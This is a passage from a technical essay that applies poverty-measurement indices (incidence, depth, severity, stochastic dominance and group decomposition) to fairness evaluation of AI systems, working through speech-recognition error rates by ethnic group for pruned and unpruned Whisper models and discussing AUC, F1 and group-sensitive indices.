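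WER can exceed 100 percent, because a transcript may contain words that nobody spoke. For the smallest of the three Whisper encoders that Kolluri and colleagues tested, the WER for Black speakers was 103.6 percent after they removed eight layers, so word accuracy is −0.036 and the gap is 1.045. Squaring a gap above 1 enlarges it, so severity can exceed depth. An evaluator can avoid this by treating negative accuracy as zero. The choice of divisor also affects the indices. Someone who thinks in error rates might divide the excess error by the 20 percent ceiling instead of the 0.80 line, which makes depth 4 times as large and severity 16 times as large. This doesn't change which model is ahead at that ceiling, but evaluators have to state which divisor they used.

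### What the weight parameter does

Depth and severity give different results because severity gives more weight to large gaps. Doubling a gap multiplies its contribution by 2^α, which is eight if α is 3. Foster and colleagues describe α as an elasticity, since increasing a unit's gap by 1 percent increases its contribution by about α percent. In the unpruned model, the gap for Black speakers is 12 times the gap for white speakers, so an utterance by a Black speaker counts 12 times as much as one by a white speaker in depth and 144 times as much in severity.

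With the ceiling at 20 percent, the unpruned and pruned models tie when α is about 1.14. The pruned model is better at lower values of α, and the unpruned model is better at higher ones. As α grows, the gap for Black speakers comes to account for nearly all of the index. Pruning increased that gap by an eighth, and 1.125 to the tenth power is about 3.2, so when α is 10 the pruned model's index is more than three times the unpruned model's.

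One way to choose α is to compare improvements. Foster and colleagues describe an example by the economist Jonathan Morduch, in which one microfinance lender reaches people at 90 percent of the poverty line and another reaches people at 50 percent. Each raises its clients' incomes by the same small amount. Incidence doesn't change, because nobody crosses the line, and depth falls equally for both lenders. Severity falls five times as much for the lender with poorer clients, because their gaps are 0.5 instead of 0.1. With α at 3, the index would fall 25 times as much for that lender.

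An evaluator could also choose α by asking how many slight failures are as bad as one serious failure. With the ceiling at 20 percent, a WER of 28 percent is a gap of 0.10 and a WER of 36 percent is a gap of 0.20. With α = 2, one utterance at 36 percent counts as much as four at 28 percent. If the people who depend on the transcripts think it is as bad as ten, α should be about 3.3. They should answer before anyone sees the results, for the same reason that they should choose the line beforehand.

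There is a further property that separates severity from indices with higher α. Suppose a failed unit with gap *g*₁ loses an amount that widens its gap by δ, and a better-off failed unit with gap *g*₂ gains the same amount. The sum of the squared gaps changes by

$$(g_1+\delta)^2 + (g_2-\delta)^2 - g_1^2 - g_2^2 = 2\delta(g_1-g_2) + 2\delta^2$$

The right-hand side depends on the two gaps only through the distance between them, so a transfer between gaps of 0.95 and 0.85 raises severity exactly as much as an equal transfer between gaps of 0.15 and 0.05. Anyone who thinks the transfer between the two very badly served users is worse needs α above 2, a condition economists call transfer sensitivity. Foster and colleagues note that such indices are rarely, if ever, used, and severity is already hard enough to explain.

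### How to read severity

The identity *P*₂ = *H*[*I*² + (1 − *I*)²*C*²] expresses *P*₂ in terms of incidence (*H*), the average gap among the failed units (*I*), and the variance of their scores divided by the square of their average score (*C*²). It follows from the fact that the average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. The square of the average gap is *I*². The average score of the failed units is *z*(1 − *I*), so the variance of their scores is *C*²*z*²(1 − *I*)². Dividing by *z*² gives the variance of their gaps, (1 − *I*)²*C*².

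In the speech example, pruning lowers *H* from 0.711 to 0.536 but raises *I* from 0.046 to 0.058 and *C*² from 0.0016 to 0.0026. The rise in *I* partly reflects an improvement, because Native American speakers, who had a small gap, no longer fail and so are no longer in the average. The table of gaps lets readers separate this effect from real harm by comparing the groups that fail under both models.

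The identity explains why severity changed, but not what the number 0.00305 means. Foster and colleagues quote IDRC, a Canadian development research agency, which asks on its poverty measurement website "what, for instance, can a squared-poverty-gap index actually signify?" and how anyone could explain the index to a government minister.

The square root of severity is easier to interpret because it is on the same scale as the gaps. It is 0.050 for the unpruned model and 0.055 for the pruned one. If every utterance had a gap of 0.050, the unpruned model's severity would be unchanged. With the line at 0.80, a gap of 0.050 means a word accuracy of 0.76, so the severity index rates the unpruned model as badly as a model with a WER of 24.0 percent on every utterance. For the pruned model, the figure is 24.4 percent. Economists have proposed the same kind of translation for poverty, called equivalent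 societal income, which is the income that would produce the same index value if everybody received it.

The root preserves the ranking of models and is subgroup consistent, so if one group's value gets worse and nothing else changes, the overall value gets worse too. But the overall root is no longer the average of the group roots. Taking the root also makes changes look smaller. For example, a 22 percent rise in severity becomes a 10 percent rise in its root. The simplest practice is to do all calculations with P₂ and report the equivalent WER next to it.

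### Moving the line

The line at 0.80 was a round number, and the result depends heavily on it. In each cell below, the first figure is for the unpruned model and the second for the model with two layers removed.

| WER ceiling | Incidence (P₀) | Depth (P₁) | Severity (P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 81.7%, 81.7% | 0.0787, 0.0742 | 0.00865, 0.00863 |
| 20% | 71.1%, 53.6% | 0.0325, 0.0310 | 0.00250, 0.00305 |
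| 20.2% | 71.1%, 32.4% | 0.0308, 0.0300 | 0.00236, 0.00291 |
| 21% | 49.8%, 32.4% | 0.0250, 0.0270 | 0.00184, 0.00239 |
| 25% | 29.5%, 29.5% | 0.0087, 0.0122 | 0.00025, 0.00050 |
| 27.5% | 0%, 29.5% | 0, 0.0024 | 0, 0.00002 |

Raising the ceiling from 20 to 20.2 percent cuts the pruned model's incidence from 53.6 to 32.4 percent, because white speakers have a WER of 20.1 percent and account for 21 percent of the utterances. Rounding also matters, because the published WER for Hispanic speakers under the unpruned model is 20.0 percent, exactly at the ceiling. If the unrounded figure were 20.04, the model would count as failing them, and incidence would be 81.7 percent instead of 71.1. Incidence is this sensitive partly because group rates make thousands of utterances cross the ceiling together. With a separate score for each speaker, it would change more gradually.

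Depth and severity change smoothly with the ceiling, but they can still favor different models at different ceilings. The pruned model has lower depth at ceilings below about 20.4 percent and higher depth above that. For severity, the two models tie at about 15.1 percent, and the unpruned model is better at any higher ceiling that some group exceeds. With α at 3, the tie is at about 7.6 percent. A higher α widens the range of ceilings at which the harm to Black speakers outweighs the gains to others.

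Kolluri and colleagues use their own limit, treating a version as usable if its WER over all utterances is at most 40 percent. If that limit is applied to each group, all three indices are zero until six layers are removed, when the WER for Black speakers reaches 42.8 percent. The indices would therefore be the same for the unpruned model and the model with two layers removed.

### Curves that cover every line

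A table of six ceilings doesn't show what happens between them. Economists therefore plot each index against the poverty line. Ravallion named the three plots the poverty incidence, deficit and severity curves.

The incidence curve is the cumulative distribution function of the scores: its height at *z* is the share of units with scores below *z*. The other two curves follow from it by taking areas. Consider a single unit with score *y*. As the line rises from zero, the unit's shortfall stays at zero until the line reaches *y* and then grows point for point with the line. The shortfall is therefore the area under a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at *y*. Averaging over all units, and then taking the area once more, gives

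$$z\,P_1(z) = \int_0^z P_0(t)\,dt, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 P_2(z) = \int_0^z t\,P_1(t)\,dt$$

The deficit curve plots *z* times depth, and the severity curve plots a constant times *z*² times severity. Multiplying by *z* or *z*² doesn't affect a comparison of two models at the same line.

Model A has first-order stochastic dominance over model B if A's incidence curve is nowhere above B's. Second-order dominance is the same condition for the deficit curves, and third-order dominance for the severity curves. Each order implies the next, because if one curve is nowhere above another, the area under it up to any line can't be larger. The reverse doesn't hold, because A's incidence curve can rise above B's at higher lines while the area under it stays no larger, as long as A's curve is far enough below B's at lower lines.

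Stochastic dominance was already a standard tool for analyzing financial risk. After Greer presented the FGT measure at Cornell, the economist Nick Kiefer noticed that P₂ resembled a measure of an investment's downside risk and suggested a paper on the subject. Foster followed this up, and he and Anthony Shorrocks later worked out the link between the FGT indices and the three orders of stochastic dominance.

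The curves for the speech models start at very low accuracy, which means a very high WER ceiling. The pruned model's incidence curve rises above zero first, at an accuracy of 0.719, because its WER for Black speakers is 28.1 percent. The unpruned model's curve follows at 0.728. At every accuracy line above 0.728, the pruned model's incidence is equal or lower. The incidence curves cross only once, and someone who looked only at them would think the pruned model was better or equal almost everywhere. The deficit curves cross at a ceiling of about 20.4 percent and the severity curves at about 15.1 percent, so neither model dominates the other at any of the three orders.

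The pruned model could not dominate at a higher order either. When the line is set between accuracies of 0.719 and 0.728, the pruned model has failed units and the unpruned model has none, so the pruned model's index is higher for every α. A model whose worst score is lower than another's can't dominate it at any order. This rule protects the worst-off, but it also lets a single freak result rule out dominance. In practice, tests therefore often cover only a limited range of lines, where there are enough data to draw a conclusion.

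Some crossings don't matter. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* discusses data from Georgia in which the poverty gap was lower in 2006 than in 2003 only if the poverty line was about 320 lari, which it describes as very high and unlikely to be chosen. The crossing at a WER ceiling of 20.4 percent can't be dismissed, because it is right next to the ceiling of 20 percent.

### Agreement across whole classes of measures

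Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, extended these results to measures outside the FGT family. Official statistics in the United States and Britain showed that poverty had risen between the 1970s and the 1980s, and critics questioned how the statisticians had measured it. Atkinson accepted that people would choose different poverty lines and indices, and looked for conditions under which all these choices would lead to the same conclusion.

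Suppose an index is the average of some function *p*(*y*) that measures how badly off each unit is. The function falls continuously as the score rises and reaches zero at the line. The index can then be written in terms of the incidence curve alone:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} p(y_i) = \int_0^z w(t)\,P_0(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = -p'(t) \ge 0$$

The weight *w*(*t*) is how steeply *p* falls at *t*. It varies between indices but is never negative. If model A's incidence is no higher than model B's at every line up to *z*, then A's index can't be higher, whatever the weights are. So first-order dominance up to some maximum line settles the comparison at every line up to that maximum, for every index of this kind that satisfies monotonicity. If the deficit curves are ordered, a similar argument covers every such index that also satisfies the transfer condition.

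This makes the mixed result for the speech models more definite. At every ceiling from 23 percent upward, the unpruned model has equal or lower incidence, so pruning brings no improvement on any measure in Atkinson's first class. At every ceiling from 20.4 percent upward, the unpruned model has equal or lower depth, so the same is true of every measure that also satisfies the transfer condition. People who disagree about α and the exact ceiling can therefore still reject pruning, provided that they set the ceiling at a WER of 20.4 percent or higher and don't favor lowering a better-served group's WER by raising a worse-served group's by the same amount.

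The other versions are easy to compare because removing four layers instead of two raises the WER of every group, and so does each later step. The versions with no layers or two layers removed therefore dominate the version with four removed at first order, that version dominates the one with six removed, and so on. No choice of line or α can reverse these rankings. The result is also clear on Common Voice English, where the first pruning step raises the WER of all three accent groups that Kolluri and colleagues report.

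Kolluri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the medium-sized Whisper encoder, which has 24 layers. Without pruning, its WER was 20.4 percent over all utterances and 27.0 percent for Black speakers. At a ceiling of 20 percent, its incidence is 32.4 percent, its depth is 0.0268 and its severity is 0.0023, all lower than for either version of the large model. It doesn't dominate them at first order, because its WER for Native Hawaiian speakers, 14.8 percent, is higher than theirs. But its deficit curve is nowhere above theirs, so it dominates both at second order. On these figures, the medium model is a better choice than the large model, whether or not two layers are removed from the large one.

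One model dominates another at second order exactly when the average score of its worst-served units is at least as high as the other's, whether the average covers the bottom 5 percent, the bottom 10 percent or any other share up to 100 percent. At 100 percent, the average is the ordinary mean, so a model with a lower mean than another can never dominate it.

### When dominance almost holds

Kolluri and colleagues also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a language model by training a small number of added weights. For the unpruned large model, it lowered the WER over all utterances from 21.6 to 17.7 percent. With the ceiling set at 20 percent, Black speakers are the only group still above it, with a WER of 24.4 percent, so incidence falls to 29.5 percent, depth to 0.0162 and severity to 0.0009. But the ratio of the WER for Black speakers to that for Asian speakers rose from 1.99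 to 2.20, because the WER for Asian speakers fell by a larger proportion. The FGT indices don't reflect this widening, since Asian speakers were already below the ceiling.

With LoRA, removing two layers raises every group's WER, and the average from 17.7 to 18.9 percent. The large model without LoRA is the only case in which the average did not show the harm.

The adapted model narrowly fails to dominate the original at first order, but it does dominate at second order. Kolluri and colleagues write that LoRA lowered the WER of every group at every depth, but their figures show WER rising from 13.4 to 13.8 percent for Native Hawaiian speakers in the unpruned model. As a result, the adapted model has slightly higher incidence at ceilings between 13.7 and 13.8 percent. Rejecting first-order dominance because of a tenth of a point seems excessive.

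Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use a test that tolerates small violations. Let *Q*(*t*) be the score of the unit at position *t* when a model's units are ranked from worst to best, with *t* running from 0 to 1. The violation ratio for the claim that A dominates B at first order is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;Q_B(t)-Q_A(t)\big)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(Q_B(t)-Q_A(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

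The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. The second-order version replaces each *Q*(*t*) with the total score accumulated from the bottom of the ranking up to *t*. A almost dominates B if the ratio is below a threshold by a statistically significant margin, and Nitsure and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. With the adapted speech model as A and the original as B, the first-order ratio is about 0.00002, which passes easily.

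The same test gives much less reassuring results for pruning. For the claim that the model with two layers removed dominates the unpruned model, the ratio is 0.21 at first order and 0.20 at second order. The second-order test is supposed to be more cautious, but it barely changes the result here. Ignoring sampling error, the pruned model passes at a threshold of 0.25 and fails at 0.08. The first-order violation comes entirely from additional errors for Black speakers. Choosing a threshold for "almost" dominance therefore means deciding how much harm to the worst-served people is acceptable in return for gains elsewhere, and 0.25 is too lenient for this purpose.

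Nitsure and colleagues designed the test to rank language models. In one experiment, they compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality metrics into one score for each response. They calculated the violation ratio for every pair of models and ranked each model by its average ratio, so they did not have to choose a threshold. Flan-T5 came close to last in the dominance rankings. It came sixth on mean win rate, a measure used by many leaderboards that records how often one model's score beats another's. A win rate counts a narrow loss and a large one the same, so it did not reflect how poor some of Flan-T5's responses were.

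A second experiment tested five open models from 2023 for toxic language, using about 20,000 prompts and ten completions for each. First- and second-order rankings mostly agreed, and the larger Llama 2 models produced more toxic text than the smaller ones. The unit in both experiments is a single response, so a model could rank well even if all its worst responses went to the same few users. An evaluator could apply the same method to each user's average score instead.

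Later work applies dominance to several metrics without first merging them. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, developed a test that accounts for dependence between a language model's scores on different metrics. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, combined an automatic metric with ordinal human ratings. They compared human writing with five methods of generating text with a language model and found none that was systematically better than the human writing on all the measures together. Their procedure returns the options that no other option strictly dominates, instead of a full ranking, so it often leaves more than one candidate.

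In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used dominance in training rather than evaluation. Earlier methods trained a language model to be helpful while keeping the average harmfulness of its responses below a limit. They replaced the average with a first-order comparison between the harm-score distributions of the new model and a reference model. Their models gave less harmful responses than models trained with a limit on the average, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and remained competitive in helpfulness. But the constraint only adds up the improvements over the parts of the distribution where the new model is less harmful, and requires that sum to reach a set total. Parts where it is more harmful count as zero, so a model can meet the constraint even if its worst responses have become worse.

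## Breaking the total down by group, and when the breakdown fails

An evaluator can calculate how much of the speech model's failure falls on Black speakers, because the overall value of every FGT index is the average of the group values, weighted by group size.

Let *w*ₖ be group *k*'s share of all units, and let *P*ₖ be the index for that group's members alone, with the same line. Let *f*(*y*ᵢ) again be what unit *i* adds to the sum. Sorting the units by group then gives

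$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} f(y_i) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,P_k = \sum_k w_k P_k$$

Economists call this additive decomposition. It is exact, whereas inequality indices need an additional term for the differences between groups. A group's contribution is its term as a share of the total, *w*ₖ*P*ₖ/*P*, and the contributions add up to 100 percent. These are the contributions for the unpruned speech model, with the WER ceiling at 20 percent:

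| Group | Share of utterances | Share of incidence | Share of depth | Share of severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29.5% | 42% | 82% | 95% |
| Native American | 17.5% | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| White | 21.3% | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Middle Eastern and North African | 2.8% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| The three groups at or below the ceiling | 28.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black speakers account for 42, 82 or 95 percent of the failure, depending on the index, so a group's share means little unless the evaluator names the index. The 95 percent figure is probably too high, because scoring each utterance would reveal some bad transcripts in the other groups too.

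A change in the total can be split by group in the same way, as long as the group shares stay fixed. After the first pruning step, the loss for Black speakers equals 116 percent of the net rise in severity, and gains for other groups offset the extra 16 percent. Poverty economists use the method mainly to find where progress came from. Foster and colleagues cite Huppi and Ravallion's 1991 study of Indonesia, which split poverty by sector of employment and found that rural farming accounted for most of the poverty and most of its reduction between 1984 and 1987.

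A group's contribution depends on both its size and how badly the system serves it. Middle Eastern and North African speakers have the second-highest error rate but account for only 3 percent of depth, because they supply so few utterances. Dividing a group's contribution by its share of the units removes the effect of size and leaves *P*ₖ/*P*, which Rodgers and Rodgers proposed in 1991 as a measure of a group's poverty intensity. For depth, this ratio is 2.8 for Black speakers, 1.2 for Middle Eastern and North African speakers and 0.6 for Native American speakers.

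A group's contribution also depends on how the model performs for other groups. When Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers, the WER for Black speakers rose from 27.2 to 51.0 percent and their own depth rose from 0.09 to 0.39. Yet their contribution to overall depth fell from 82 to 53 percent, because by then the model was failing every other group as well. Anyone who tracked only the contribution would think the model had improved for Black speakers, so a table of contributions should always include each group's index.

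### Subgroup consistency

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a hypothetical analyst evaluating a local anti-poverty program in a country with two regions of equal size. Poverty has fallen significantly in both regions, but the national figure has risen. This would be hard to explain to policymakers, and the contradiction may come entirely from the choice of measure.

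Subgroup consistency rules this out by requiring the overall index to rise whenever one group's index rises while the other groups' indices and all group sizes stay the same. Any index with additive decomposition has this property, because raising one *P*ₖ in a weighted sum with fixed positive weights raises the sum. Foster and Shorrocks proved a near converse in 1991. They showed that a continuous, subgroup-consistent index must be an increasing transformation of a decomposable one, as the square root of severity is.

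An increasing transformation never changes a ranking, so an evaluator who only wants to rank models and insists on consistency loses nothing by choosing a decomposable index. As Foster pointed out in 1984, decomposition is essential only when the evaluator wants to know each group's contribution to the total. Early drafts of the original FGT paper lacked the consistency property. Foster and colleagues recall adding it after a referee asked for a conceptual reason to want additive decomposition.

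Sen's index is not subgroup consistent. In the form that Foster and colleagues give, it is

$$S = H\left[I + (1-I)\,G\right]$$

where *H* is incidence, *I* is the average gap among the poor, and *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of poor people's incomes. Take a poverty line of 100 and two regions with two people each, all of them poor. Only the incomes in region 1 change.

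| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes before | 60, 76 | 58, 86 | 58, 60, 76, 86 |
| Sen's index before | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.3625 |
| Incomes after | 64, 68 | 58, 86 | 58, 64, 68, 86 |
| Sen's index after | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.365 |

By Sen's index, poverty falls in region 1, stays the same in region 2 and rises in the country as a whole. This happens because the index weights each poor person's gap by rank, and the weights change when the regions are combined. Within region 1, the poorer resident's gap has a weight of 3 and the other's has a weight of 1. Among all four poor people in the country, the weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the residents of region 1 have the middle two. The poorer resident gains 4 and the other loses 8, so the weighted gain exceeds the weighted loss in the region (12 against 8) but not in the country (20 against 24). Severity weights each gap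 by its own size, so a person's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the comparison. Severity rises in both region 1 (from 0.109 to 0.116) and the country (from 0.103 to 0.107).

Few AI evaluators will use Sen's index, but many are likely to report the average gap among failed users only. That average can rise when a model improves, and it isn't subgroup consistent. Suppose a system serves two groups of 100 users. It fails 20 users in group 1, with an average gap of 0.50, and 80 in group 2, with an average gap of 0.10. After an update, it still fails 20 users in group 1, with an average gap of 0.48, but only 20 in group 2, with an average gap of 0.09. The average gap among failed users has fallen in each group, but across both groups it has risen from 0.18 to 0.285, because group 1 now makes up half of the failed users instead of a fifth. Depth falls from 0.09 to 0.057.

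Sen argued in 2006 against requiring consistency at all, partly because the requirement covers every possible partition of the population, meaningful or not. It applies to users grouped by dialect, but also to users grouped by the first letter of their surname, and even to groups of one person each. With groups of one, the index can depend only on how badly off each person is alone, so consistency excludes any measure in which one person's deprivation depends on what other people have.

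Foster and colleagues reply that Sen's objection is to measures that treat everyone alike and look at a single dimension of life. They take it as a reason to measure more dimensions while keeping consistency. This works well when the missing information is about the person. If a transcription error does more harm to a deaf user, for example, an evaluator can record that in another score. It works less well when people compete, as when job applicants all use the same AI system. Their scores would have to include their standing relative to each other, so one group's index could hardly ever change while the others' stayed the same, and the consistency requirement would rarely apply. In transcription, translation or medical questions, one user's bad result usually doesn't depend on another's good one, so Sen's objection is much weaker.

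### Overlapping slices

The decomposition requires each unit to belong to exactly one group, but evaluators' slices usually overlap. Suppose a system fails 10 users, all with the same gap. Eight of them are over 65, and seven are not native speakers of the system's language. These slices contribute 80 and 70 percent of the total, which add up to 150 percent because at least five users are in both.

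The speech study has the same problem, since Fair-Speech labels every utterance by five characteristics. Kolluri and colleagues found that WER was 3.3 points higher for male speakers than for female speakers in the unpruned model, and 11.1 points higher after they removed eight layers. An error in a Black man's transcript counts in both the breakdown by ethnicity and the breakdown by gender. Each breakdown is valid by itself, but contributions from the two can't be added together, and separate tables don't show how much the harm to men overlaps with the harm to Black speakers.

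We can restore a partition by crossing the characteristics, so that Black men over 65 become one group and Black women over 65 another. But the number of groups grows quickly with each added characteristic. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses a chest X-ray dataset that records 20 attributes, such as the patient's sex and age, other illnesses and image artifacts. Even if each attribute had only two values, crossing them all would give more than a million groups, far more than the 22,281 images in the test set.

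Bissoto and colleagues avoided crossing the attributes by giving each image the average accuracy of all the slices it belongs to. But an image in one very bad slice and nineteen ordinary ones then gets a nearly ordinary average. It is more practical to choose one partition before seeing any results, calculate contributions only for the groups in that partition, and report just the index and size of every other slice.

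### Group sizes

Suppose a system fails 10 percent of the users in one group and 40 percent in another, and each group makes up half of the users. Overall incidence is 0.25. A year later the rates are the same, but the first group makes up 30 percent of the users and the second 70 percent. Overall incidence is now 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31, an increase of almost a quarter that comes entirely from the change in the groups' shares.

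Subramanian (2005), in *Reckoning Inter-group Poverty Differentials in the Measurement of Aggregate Poverty*, notes that analysts have to separate the two sources of change when group sizes differ. One exact way to do this uses the average of the old and new values. With a prime for the later evaluation,

$$P' - P = \sum_k \frac{w_k + w_k'}{2}\,(P_k' - P_k) + \sum_k \frac{P_k + P_k'}{2}\,(w_k' - w_k)$$

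The first sum is the effect of changes within groups, and the second is the effect of changes in their sizes. If the system also improved over the year, so that the rates fell to 0.08 and 0.36, incidence would be 0.276, still higher than the original 0.25. The improvement within groups would lower it by 0.032, and the change in group sizes would raise it by 0.058.

A support team needs to know that the system fails a larger share of its users than it did a year ago, but a developer deciding whether to keep the new version needs to know its effect within each group. Testing both versions on the same data avoids the problem because the group sizes stay the same, as they did in the speech study.

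A fixed test set can still have the wrong mix of people for a given product. Black speakers supply 29.5 percent of the utterances in Fair-Speech, and few products will have exactly that share. The decomposition lets anyone with the group indices recalculate the total for their own users by changing the weights. If each of the seven ethnic groups counts equally, the first pruning step lowers depth from 0.0220 to 0.0188 and raises severity from 0.00142 to 0.00158. The large share of Black speakers therefore doesn't explain why depth and severity move in opposite directions, although equal weighting reduces the rise in severity from 22 to 12 percent.

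Weighting by size also means a small group has little effect on the total. Bissoto and colleagues trained a classifier to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones and used software to sort the test images into 15 subgroups without using demographic labels. In one subgroup of 738 images, the classifier got only 5 percent right. The test set had 68,496 images, so raising the subgroup's accuracy from 5 to 95 percent would raise overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

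If the units are subgroups and the line is at 0.80, this subgroup has a gap of 0.94. It adds 0.011 to incidence, 0.010 to depth and 0.009 to severity, so a higher α makes it add less. A group with 0.1 percent of the users cannot add more than 0.001 to any FGT index, even if the system is useless to all of them. The group may still account for a large share of the index if the system fails few other people, so it can stand out in the breakdown even though it adds little to the total.

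The 5 percent accuracy may partly reflect how the software groups images, which depends in part on the classifier's own predictions. Of the 738 images, 721 show benign lesions, so the classifier must have wrongly called at least 680 of them malignant. Because cancer is rare in the data, a subgroup made up largely of images the classifier called malignant will have low accuracy even if the classifier is a reasonable screening tool. On the chest X-rays, the same method found subgroups with accuracy below 60 percent, while most had around 90 percent. The low-accuracy subgroups did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so breaking an index down by the recorded demographic groups would have missed them.

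### Metrics that are not averages over people

Developers often evaluate risk-prediction models by their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who has the condition being predicted than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The AUC is therefore an average over such pairs of people, and many pairs contain people from different groups.

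The overall AUC is not always a weighted average of the group AUCs. Suppose two groups each have one sick and one healthy person. In group 1, the model gives the sick person a risk of 0.3 and the healthy person 0.2. In group 2, it gives them 0.9 and 0.8. The sick person has the higher risk in each group, so both group AUCs are 1. But the model gives the healthy person in group 2 a higher risk than the sick person in group 1, so it ranks only three of the four sick-healthy pairs correctly, and the overall AUC is 0.75.

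Hospitals usually apply one treatment threshold to everybody, so mistakes in ranking patients from different groups affect who gets treated. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues measured these mistakes for PREVENT, a model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They used the concordance index, which is similar to AUC but measures how well the model predicts which of two patients has the event earlier. For each group, they compared the usual index, calculated only from pairs within the group, with a new one calculated from every pair that includes at least one member of the group. The test data covered 166,088 US patients.

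| Patients | Pairs within the group | All pairs with a member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 |
| Private insurance | 0.787 | 0.816 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 |

The gap between patients with public and private insurance grows from 0.104 to 0.186 when the calculation includes pairs across groups. The three racial groups have almost identical figures when it uses only pairs within each group, but the figure for Asian patients is clearly higher when pairs across groups are included.

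The result depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with AUC, which considers only whether a patient had the event. The broader figure was then lowest for Asian patients, at 0.710, compared with 0.790 for Black patients and 0.789 for white patients. For public insurance, it rose from 0.630 to 0.825. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as "related but not identical", which understates the difference, since the model ranks Asian patients more accurately than others by one metric and less accurately by the other. They also warn that the new figures are very uncertain for small groups.

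The new figures don't restore the decomposition either. A pair of one Black and one white patient counts toward both groups, so the groups overlap just as slices do. The overall AUC breaks down exactly over pairs of groups, but this takes *k*² figures for *k* groups, and there is no obvious way to divide the error from a wrongly ordered pair between its two groups.

The F1 score has a different defect. It is a common metric for classifiers:

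$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here *TP* is the number of cases the model finds, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of cases it misses. Suppose group 1 has 40 sick and 60 healthy people, and the model finds 10 of the sick with no false alarms. Its F1 is 20/50, or 0.40. A new version finds 30 of the sick with 50 false alarms, so its F1 is 60/120, or 0.50. In group 2, both versions find 45 of 50 sick people with 5 false alarms, so F1 is 0.90. For the two groups combined, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.68, even though it rises in group 1 and stays the same in group 2.

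The overall F1 is an average of the group values weighted by each group's denominator, which depends on the model's predictions. Group 1's weight went from a third to more than a half because the new version raised so many alarms. Word error rate avoids this problem because its denominator is the number of words spoken, which doesn't depend on the model. The overall rate is therefore exactly the average of the group rates, weighted by words spoken. To break failures down by group, an evaluator needs a score for each person that doesn't depend on anyone else. AUC and F1 don't provide one, so an evaluator can report them alongside the index but can't use them to compute it.

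### Who is failed

Suppose a system has ten users in two groups of five, and it fails four of them, each with a gap of 0.25. Overall incidence is 0.40, depth is 0.10 and severity is 0.025, whether all four failed users are in one group or each group has two. Only the breakdown by group distinguishes the two cases. Incidence is 0.80 in one group and zero in the other in the first case, and 0.40 in both groups in the second.

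The reason is symmetry, which requires that an index not change when two people swap scores. Subramanian (2004), in *Social Groups and Economic Poverty*, gives an example with two groups of equal size, one of them historically disadvantaged. If 70 percent of the disadvantaged group and 30 percent of the other group are poor, the overall headcount is 0.5. If a redistribution of income changes the shares to 60 and 40 percent, the headcount is still 0.5. Someone who thinks the groups should share poverty more equally will want the index to fall.

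Symmetry means that nobody's identity affects how much their poverty counts. This seems fair, but Subramanian objects that it leaves no room for correcting past discrimination, which requires paying attention to people's groups. Subramanian's 2005 paper also develops a practical reason to consider groups, which is that how badly off a person is may depend partly on how the rest of their group is doing. For example, a student with unusable lecture captions can borrow notes from classmates, unless the captions fail for those classmates too.

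Subramanian calls the desired property subgroup sensitivity. It requires a poverty index to fall when the poorer group becomes less poor and the other group poorer, provided that the average income of the poor stays the same and the groups don't change places. This property conflicts with symmetry. Suppose the poverty line is 50, and the poor people in one group have incomes of 10 and 20 while those in the other have 30 and 40. If the person with 20 and the person with 30 swap incomes, the groups become more equal, so subgroup sensitivity requires the index to fall. But the list of incomes hasn't changed, so symmetry requires the index to stay the same. Subramanian proves a similar conflict with the transfer condition. An index that responds to inequality between groups in this way therefore cannot have all the properties that severity has.

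The simplest such index replaces the average of the group indices with their root mean square, an idea adapted from Anand and Sen's gender-adjusted version of the Human Development Index:

$$P_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k P_k^2} = P\sqrt{1 + C^2}$$

Here *C*² is the variance of the group indices divided by the square of their average, so the index is the ordinary poverty measure multiplied by a penalty for inequality between groups.

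Another type uses the groups' ranks. Majumdar and Subramanian (2001), in *Capability Failure and Group Disparities*, combined deprivation in lifespan, knowledge and income into a Capability Failure Ratio, adjusted it for inequality and applied it to the states of India. As Subramanian writes this type of index for *K* groups, numbered from worst-off to best-off,

$$P_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[(K-1-j)\,w_j + W_j\right]P_j$$

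where *W*ⱼ is the share of people in group *j* and all groups better off than it. The third type comes from a graph. Its curve starts with the worst-off group and adds up *w*ₖ*P*ₖ one group at a time. Twice the area under the curve gives an index equal to *P*(1 + *G*), where *G* is now the Gini coefficient of the group indices.

| Index | Headcounts of 0.7 and 0.3 | Headcounts of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
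| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Root mean square | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Rank weights | 0.70 | 0.60 |
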